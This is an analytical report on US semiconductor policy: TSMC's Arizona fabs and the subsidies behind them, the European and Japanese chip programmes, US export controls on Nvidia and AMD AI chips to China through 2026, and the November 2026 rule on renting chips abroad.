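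TSMC also postponed the second fab, to 2028, partly because it did not know how much government money it would get. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). That is still about a year later than the 2022 plan.

Labour may remain a problem as more plants go up. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects 67,000 of the American jobs the industry creates between 2023 and 2030, more than half, to be unfilled in 2030.

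In 2023 TSMC's finance chief said that constructing a fab building in the United States could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan, but AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost only 5% to 20% more than chips from Taiwan. Both figures can be right, because most of the money for a fab goes on machines, and an EUV machine costs about the same in Phoenix as in Taiwan.

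TSMC raised its planned investment to $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). At a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that the official figure was still $265 billion and that Wei had been referring to the July increase. The White House repeated the $365 billion figure, according to KSEV Radio's *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). TSMC's figure is more credible because the company is spending the money and the Commerce Department gave the same total in July.

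The table draws mainly on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and TSMC's description of the site. A16 is a process that follows 2 nm.

| Plant | Process | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete; volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction; volume production planned by the end of the decade |
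| First packaging plant | | Early construction |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Construction started on 4 December; no production date |
| Fourth and sixth fabs, second packaging plant | 2 nm or newer for the fabs | In current plans; no production date |
| Four more plants | 2 nm and below | Pledged in July 2026 |

Only one of the twelve plants is producing chips. It will make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, along with processors for Nvidia. AMD has tested server processors there and plans to make its next generation in Arizona on a 2 nm process (AMD, 2026).

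TSMC started the fifth fab less than four weeks before the tax credit's deadline. Any plant it begins after 2026 will miss the credit unless Congress extends the deadline, which makes the last four pledges less certain.

### How much American demand Phoenix could meet

TSMC does not publish the site's output, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. The company earned about $32 billion from its advanced processes (7 nm and below) in the second quarter of 2026. At around $20,000 a wafer, a common industry estimate of the price, it sold about 1.6 million wafers, or 530,000 a month. American customers provide roughly three quarters of TSMC's revenue, so they would need about 400,000 of these wafers a month.

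TSMC planned to make 20,000 wafers a month at the first fab, which would meet 5% of this demand. In 2022 it expected the first two fabs together to make 50,000 a month (600,000 a year), which would meet about 12%. The percentage will be lower if demand grows before the second fab reaches full capacity. It would be higher if the demand estimate counted only chips used in the United States, since American companies sell many of their phones and computers abroad.

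TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer processes would be in Arizona once its $165 billion plan was complete. If American customers still took three quarters of TSMC's output from these processes, the Arizona plants could meet 40% of their needs (0.30 ÷ 0.75). The four extra plants might raise that share above half, but probably not before the 2030s, and not if TSMC expands equally fast in Taiwan.

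According to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*, Lutnick has predicted that American-made chips will supply half of domestic consumption, up from less than 2% when Trump took office. The 2% figure is hard to reconcile with Trump's proclamation, which states that the United States fully manufactures about 10% of the chips it needs. Lutnick may have meant only the most advanced chips.

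In an emergency, the first fab could be more useful for AI than the 5% figure suggests, because phones and computers use most of the wafers. If TSMC used all 20,000 wafers a month for H100-sized dies and got 27 working dies from each, it would make 540,000 a month.

Dies made at TSMC's Phoenix site would still need packaging, and most of that capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC has only started building its Arizona packaging plant, and the American company Amkor has delayed the opening of its plant nearby from 2027 to 2028. The Phoenix site also relies on TSMC's engineers in Taiwan. If a blockade cut off their support, the site could probably keep running its existing processes as long as its spare parts and chemicals lasted, but it would struggle to introduce new ones. Taiwan's N-2 rule could delay the newest processes even in peacetime. AMD wants to use TSMC's A14 process in Arizona. TSMC plans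 to introduce A14 in 2028, but under a strict reading of the rule, AMD would have to wait until TSMC was two generations further on.

### Whether the insurance is worth the price

Supporters of the subsidies see them as insurance against losing Taiwan's factories. On that view, public support pays for itself if:

probability of a halt × loss avoided > cost of the support

Suppose the support costs $100 billion and the American plants would save the economy $500 billion if production in Taiwan stopped. The policy is worthwhile if the chance of a halt during the plants' lifetime is above 20%. If the plants would save only $200 billion, the chance has to be above 50%.

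The loss avoided is the hardest number to estimate. In Bloomberg's war scenario, the United States loses about $2 trillion, but much of that comes from lost trade and falling markets, which a factory in Arizona could not prevent. But a plant that supplies a tenth of the chips might prevent more than a tenth of the damage from a shortage, because the Defense Production Act lets the government require manufacturers to fill its most urgent orders first.

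Subsidies are wasted if companies would have built the plants anyway. TSMC chose Phoenix two years before the CHIPS Act, and Wei said that the latest $100 billion was to "support the strong multiyear demand from our leading U.S. customers", according to Fortune (2026). However, chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier subsidy bill, according to a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. This timing suggests that they were counting on the money. Lutnick credits tariffs, and CBS News reported that TSMC made its March 2025 pledge while Trump was threatening a 25% tariff on chips from Taiwan.

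All three probably played a part. Demand best explains the earlier opening of the second fab, since customers asked for it and TSMC received no new grant. The case that subsidies mattered is stronger for the first fab, which TSMC planned before the AI boom and had to build without an experienced local workforce.

Several governments are subsidising similar plants, and together they could build too many. Some duplication is intended, so that one plant can keep producing chips if another cannot. But a backup plant needs enough customers in normal times too, because its engineers get no practice while it sits idle. Customers are easy to find while AI chips are scarce. If demand fell, companies would have to choose which plants to run, and the more expensive American ones might be among the first to cut production. The US government might then have to subsidise their running costs as well.

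Political favour is a more serious objection to the Intel stake than to the original grants. The Congressional Research Service cites critics who expect "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism". The government owns a tenth of Intel and also sets the tariffs that Intel's competitors pay, so a tariff on TSMC's chips could raise the value of the government's Intel shares. The government also appears to choose its shareholdings case by case. GlobalFoundries kept its grant without giving up equity, while the government proposed giving USA Rare Earth CHIPS Act money in exchange for shares.

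Defenders of the stake reply that the United States needs an American company able to make leading-edge chips, and that Intel is the only candidate. That is a good reason to support Intel, but it does not explain why the government gave up the milestones. The government could have taken shares and still paid in stages as Intel built its plants.

### Europe and Japan

The European Union aims to produce 20% of the world's chips, by value, in 2030. Its Chips Act has been in force since September 2023. In April 2025, the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach the target. It cited the European Commission's own forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030. The Commission controls about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion it expects governments and companies to spend, so it has little power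 to direct the effort. Much of the planned capacity also depends on a few large projects. In July 2025, Intel cancelled a €30 billion site in Magdeburg, for which Germany had offered nearly €10 billion. TSMC and three European partners are still building a plant in Dresden with up to €5 billion in German aid, but it will make chips of 12 nm and above for cars and industry, which cannot replace the AI chips that Europe gets from Taiwan.

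Japan has put much of its money into Rapidus, a company that has never mass-produced a chip. Eight Japanese firms, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 with only ¥7.3 billion. By late 2025 the government planned to raise its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion, or roughly $19 billion. Rapidus uses 2 nm technology from IBM, made its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and plans mass production in Hokkaido in 2027. It wants to win customers by delivering small orders quickly, to avoid competing directly with TSMC. But small orders give its engineers fewer wafers to learn from, so it may struggle to improve its yield. TSMC completed a subsidised plant for older chips in Kumamoto in 2024 and is building a leading-edge fab next to it, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Rapidus fails, Japan could still have advanced production, but a foreign company would control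 it.

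## US limits on selling AI chips to China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, the US government has limited which AI chips American companies may sell to China, and it has rewritten the limits several times. Nvidia twice designed weaker chips to comply with them. In 2025, President Trump began to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. Since then, the Chinese government has held back many of the purchases that the US permits.

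### The first thresholds, and the A800 and H800

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure equivalent to TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 GB a second. The newer H100 easily exceeded both.

The second threshold made some sense, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and chips with slow links sit idle part of the time, waiting for data from other chips. But Nvidia could get under the threshold without slowing the processor. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link cut to 400 GB a second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023.

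Skilled engineers could work around the slower link. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work so that the chips calculated while they exchanged data.

### The 2023 thresholds, and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a second measure of the processor:

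performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimetres

Without this measure, a company could have sold small, fast dies that each fell below the TPP limit, and the customer could have combined them into something as powerful as an H100. The main thresholds for data-centre chips were:

| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
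| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which can demand a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which can demand a licence |

The density limit of 5.92 is just below the A100's figure (4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.0). The rule exempted chips for consumer products, except a few of the fastest gaming chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

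Nvidia then designed the H20, which uses the same die as the H100 with much of its arithmetic circuitry switched off. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. The density formula counts the whole die, including the disabled parts, so the H20's density is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), just under 3.2. The chip fell outside every row of the table, so Nvidia could sell it to China without even notifying BIS.

The thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, at 4,000 GB a second against 3,350. This made the H20 a good chip for running a large model, though it was a poor one for training it. A model with 100 GB of active weights can generate at most 40 tokens a second for a single user on an H20 and about 33 on an H100, even though the H100 has 6.7 times the TPP. The H20's faster memory mattered more once developers began to sell "reasoning" models, which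 generate thousands of tokens before they answer.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory or link speeds. Nvidia had made the H20 for China and had few other buyers, so it took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could not sell.

The ban lasted three months. In July the government promised to grant licences, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and during trade talks in which Washington wanted Chinese rare earth magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal,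 since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

China responded by discouraging purchases of the H20. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then pressed companies to avoid it. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark insulting. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

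### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. In a post that ArcaMax quotes, he put the government's share at 25%. The administration collects this money through the January 2026 tariff on chips entering the United States, which at least formally avoids the ban on export taxes.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but faster and larger memory. It has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, so Chinese companies could now apply for a chip far above the limits of both 2022 and 2023. For each chip, the table lists the rule that first let companies offer it to China or, if no rule did, the rule that first restricted it. The MI325X is AMD's rival to the H200, and the B200 is from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper (the H100, H200 and their variants).

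| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Rule | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | October 2022 | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | October 2022 | Free, because of its slower link |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | October 2022 | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | October 2022 | Free, because of its slower link |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | October 2023 | Free until April 2025 |
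| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | January 2026 | Case-by-case review |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | January 2026 | Case-by-case review |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | October 2023 | Licence needed, normally refused |

### How the January 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each sale without a default answer. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB a second. These limits are just above the specifications of the MI325X, the stronger of the two chips the rule gives as examples.

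The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring chips from TSMC into the United States first, where they incur the 25% tariff. Shipments to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia also face a presumption of denial, even if the same chip could be licensed for export to that company in Beijing.

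Under the volume cap, a seller must show that the total computing power of a given product it has shipped to China, measured in TPP, is no more than 50% of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it may export up to 500,000 to China. The count starts when the product first went on sale in the United States, so several years of past American sales can support a large burst of exports. As American buyers move to Blackwell and later chips, the allowance for H200s will stop growing. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero because it would have no American sales, so the rule gives Nvidia no reason to design another China-only chip like the H20.

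**Supply for American buyers.** The seller certifies that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. These promises are hard to meet in 2026 because the H200 competes with newer Nvidia chips for scarce HBM and packaging. The capacity promise covers only foundries, but a delay caused by a memory shortage would still break the promise about orders. Officials rely largely on the seller's own data to judge both promises, although BIS can check them.

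Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample it selects instead of every chip. Testing protects against mislabelled chips, but it cannot show where they go afterwards.

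**Checks on the customer.** The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, describe the buyer's physical security and submit the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users who are in, or controlled from, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips must not share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this rule could stop a cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as Chinese developers often do. American officials would find it hard to detect a breach inside a Chinese data centre.

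### Licensed, stored and delivered

The best licensing data come from Commerce Department records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the department approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Actual demand was probably lower than the number requested, since buyers who expect rationing have reason to ask for more than they need.

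AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the applications. He spoke of chips "sent to China", but the records show only that the sales were approved. Inquisitr notes that some of the buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after their licences had gone through. Being on the list also does not by itself make a company a "military end user", which the export rules define separately.

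Far fewer H200s arrived in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

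The main obstacle by then was Beijing, which was approving imports case by case. Each company's American licences were thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Hong Kong may have been the one place where the chips satisfied both governments, because US export rules treat it as part of China while mainland customs treats it as outside.

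Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters reported before sales began, that is around 90,000 H200s. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile, but Nvidia may have recorded some of the chips as sales to server makers elsewhere, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

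Kress also said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. The announcement came a day after BIS tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The argument for selling

Huang has made the best-known case for sales. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In testimony to Congress, he argued that China should have access to earlier generations of American technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

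The dependence comes mainly from software. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have years of code and experience invested in it. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of that code. If Chinese developers can buy good Nvidia chips, fewer will switch, and Huawei will have fewer customers to find faults in its products and pay for the next generation. If they cannot, they will all have to help build a Chinese alternative, which Huawei could later sell to the rest of the world.

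The argument also concerns research funding. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in about $17 billion from China, including Hong Kong, which was 13% of its revenue and more than the $12.9 billion it spent on research and development.

A president may also have diplomatic reasons to keep the option of selling chips. Washington can offer them in exchange for something it needs, as it did during the talks over magnets, and later threaten to stop selling them.

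### The argument against selling

Opponents of the sales argue that China has good engineers, plenty of electricity and a state willing to spend, but cannot make enough advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. If a lack of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, every additional chip lets them train larger models, run more experiments or serve more customers. Ten thousand H200s have about five times the processing power of the cluster that trained DeepSeek V3.

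Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing in January 2026 that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was about to take the lead but warned that more American chips could speed up its military and AI work, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). After a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that export controls had strengthened America's advantage. They published no evidence, and Mast was sponsoring a bill to tighten the controls.

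In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of protecting loopholes while claiming to want to win the AI race. Critics also doubt that selling chips to China will keep its companies dependent on US suppliers. A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips now and switch to domestic ones when those improve, and Beijing can require the switch. The United States would then have strengthened Chinese AI companies without keeping them as customers.

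### What evidence would decide between them

A simple formula separates the two positions:

net gain to China = computing power sold × (1 − d)

Here d is the amount of Chinese-made computing power that each unit of American computing power displaces. Suppose the United States sells China 100,000 H200s. If Chinese companies then cut their purchases of domestic chips by the computing power of 20,000 H200s, d is 0.2 and China gains the equivalent of 80,000. Supporters of sales argue that lost orders would weaken Huawei's future products, which requires d to be large, at least over several years. Opponents expect d to stay close to zero. As long as Chinese manufacturers can sell every chip they make, an H200 displaces almost nothing in the short run.

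The 2026 deliveries could test the sellers' argument, because ByteDance and Tencent received H200s before most of their competitors. If the two companies then ordered fewer Huawei chips than similar companies without H200s, and kept more of their new code on CUDA, that would support the argument. If they bought as many domestic chips as before, the H200s would have added to China's total supply of AI chips. The comparison would have to allow for pressure from Beijing, which may decide what these companies buy, whatever they prefer.

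Prices already give some evidence of scarcity. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), a Chinese university's procurement result in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, and a quote for an eight-chip H200 server was roughly triple its level a year earlier. The university's price was around $60,000 per card, more than twice what Nvidia reportedly planned to charge. Some of the increase reflects the worldwide memory shortage, and the quoted server price may not have been paid. But companies would not pay such prices if domestic chips met their needs.

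The claim about research money is easier to test and looks weak so far. Nvidia's research spending rose by roughly 40% in the financial year to January 2026, even though its H20 sales to China had largely stopped. Other customers have so far bought what China could not, as happened with ASML.

Beijing's behaviour supports part of each case. It has left hundreds of thousands of powerful chips outside the mainland even though Chinese companies want them, which suggests that Chinese officials also believe buying American chips would slow their domestic industry. But if they can ration imports to protect Huawei, Washington cannot create dependence by offering more. For the next few years, the evidence favours the opponents, because scarce chips clearly help the companies that receive them. Beijing never allowed large sales, so it remains untested whether they would have kept China dependent over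 a decade.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The president and the Commerce Department made all these decisions. Congress has been trying to limit their freedom to make such decisions since Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after the H200 announcement. The bill's full title, as given in Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast’s AI OVERWATCH Act*, refers to overseeing AI exports and keeping technology that could be used as a weapon from high-risk buyers.

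Mast modelled the bill on Congress's review of arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify lawmakers before licensing chips for China and other adversaries, and lawmakers would have 30 days to review the sale. The draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Tom's Hardware describes a later version that would allow the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 to be sold without a licence to buyers not on a US blacklist.

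Congress can block an arms sale only by passing a resolution that the president can veto, so in practice it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Reviewing chip sales the same way would mainly make them public and politically risky. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it, endorsing a post that said it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China.

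The Senate version, by the Republican Jim Banks, takes a different approach and presents itself as support for Trump's policy. According to the senator's announcement, published as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would do the following:

- It would extend the ban on exporting the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months.
- Before approving licences for less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, break the rules on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access.
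- Exporters would need specific licences, and the department could not give blanket approvals.

Several of these conditions resemble those in the January rule, which borrowed from Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act. That bill would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the 2025 defence bill.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is now part of the House's final version of the 2026 defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed on 9 December. The Act would bar chipmakers from selling chips in Blackwell's class to China and similar countries for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In July, Beijing had already denounced it and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs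 as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The ban would change little at first, because officials already refuse Blackwell chips by default under the January rule. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, above the ceiling of 21,000. But the ban would limit the administration's power to lift the restriction. At present, the administration can do so by rewriting a regulation, without Congress or a period of public comment. Under the Act, it would have to wait 18 months or persuade Congress to change the law.

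H200 sales would still be possible under Banks's version, but Commerce officials would be accountable to Congress for what they certify. The Act would therefore leave much of the argument over chip sales unresolved, since the H200 is the chip that Trump approved and Beijing has been keeping out. It would also limit what Trump can offer Xi Jinping in trade talks. Sacks's side sees that limit as a drawback, but supporters of stricter controls welcome it because the H20 ban showed how quickly a restriction can disappear once it becomes part of a negotiation.

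## Renting chips abroad and the US remote access rule of November 2026

While Beijing kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland, Chinese companies could still legally use Nvidia's chips by renting them in other countries. US export controls applied to shipments, so they did not cover a customer in China using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap.

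### How renting escaped the controls

A developer that rents chips uploads its data and code, trains the model remotely and downloads the finished weights, the numbers that make up the model. It can then run the model on other chips, including ones in China. A long lease therefore gives the developer much of the benefit of owning the chips. According to ForkLog, employees of iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, told the Financial Times that the company could not buy Nvidia's A100 but could rent it.

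BIS's own guidance had created the gap. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Few people were training large AI models on rented GPUs at the time.

Large US and Chinese companies used this freedom. Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, according to Osawa and Holmes's *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*. By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that such leases were legal as long as the company that owned and managed the hardware complied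 with US rules.

### The headquarters test

Since 17 November 2023, a US headquarters test has required a licence for AI chips going to any company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence to buy an H100 for its own data centre, even if the chip never leaves Singapore. A Malaysian company with Malaysian owners did not need one and could rent an H100 to Alibaba.

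For a year, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. BIS had moved the test into the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce that rule. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion. It found that the announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

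On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test had applied all along, because it predated the Diffusion Rule. But the guidance did not restrict renting. "Bona fide" data centre operators could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, and BIS did not define "bona fide". Billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the industry waited for a replacement rule, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report.

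### What the November rule requires

BIS released the 132-page rule on 16 November without first seeking public comment. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The main requirement covers AI chips going to data centres outside the United States. A seller now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will give companies covered by the headquarters test access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", meaning the TPP scores of the chips added together. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a seller deliberately ignores warning signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so a Chinese customer can still get access to a large cluster if the bureau approves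 the seller's application.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not help either, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

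The rule also covers chips that the data centre already has. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents 600 of them to a Chinese developer. Those chips total about 9.5 million TPP (600 × 15,832), below the threshold. If the developer wants 800, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand.

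Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. An operator could argue that it broke no rule if it bought its chips legally and rented them out while BIS's advice allowed this. But winning that argument would help little if the operator could no longer buy Nvidia's next chips.

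The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which pick videos or products for each user, matters most to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. They run huge recommender systems and also develop language models.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent a Chinese company more than the threshold.

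### How much a Chinese company can still rent

The table shows how many chips of each type it takes to cross the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

The 334 B200s would fit into 42 servers of eight chips each. Some cloud data centres in the United States run hundreds of thousands of chips from the same Blackwell generation, according to Tom's Hardware. A cluster of 200,000 B200s has 7.2 billion TPP, 600 times the threshold. A training run that takes one month on such a cluster would take 50 years on one at the threshold.

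The rule does not prevent a Chinese company from renting enough computing power to train a smaller model, like the one that drew the world's attention to DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which add up to about 32 million TPP. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. With 757 of the same chips, just under the threshold, the run would have taken about five months. But a company that needs five months for each attempt cannot try many ideas, and today's leading models need far more computing power.

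The threshold leaves more room for running models than for training them. Training needs fast links between chips, so a developer gains little from renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, but chips that answer users' questions can work separately. If one H200 can serve 40 users at once, as in the earlier example of a model with 100 GB of active weights, 757 can serve about 30,000, and ten such sites about 300,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

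Nvidia's H20 may not count towards the threshold, because its TPP is too low for the chip to fall under code 3A090, which the rule covers. Chinese companies could probably still rent H20s in large numbers to run their models, but few data centres outside China had reason to buy the chip.

### Why Congress wants a separate law

Under the new rule, BIS still controls the chip, and it treats renting to a Chinese company as a restricted use of that chip. This legal basis is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how some summaries describe the rule. According to the Wiley Rein alert, the rule narrows the opinions of 2009 and 2014 without completely overturning them.

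An American company does not need an export licence for a chip it buys and installs in the United States, because the chip never leaves the country. Renting that chip to a developer in Beijing therefore seems to remain outside the rule, even though American data centres hold most of the best chips.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority over access to chips through a network, wherever the chips are. The House passed one version in September 2024, which the Senate did not take up, and another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The act would also make the controls harder to challenge in court, because BIS would no longer have to stretch its power over shipments to cover a service.

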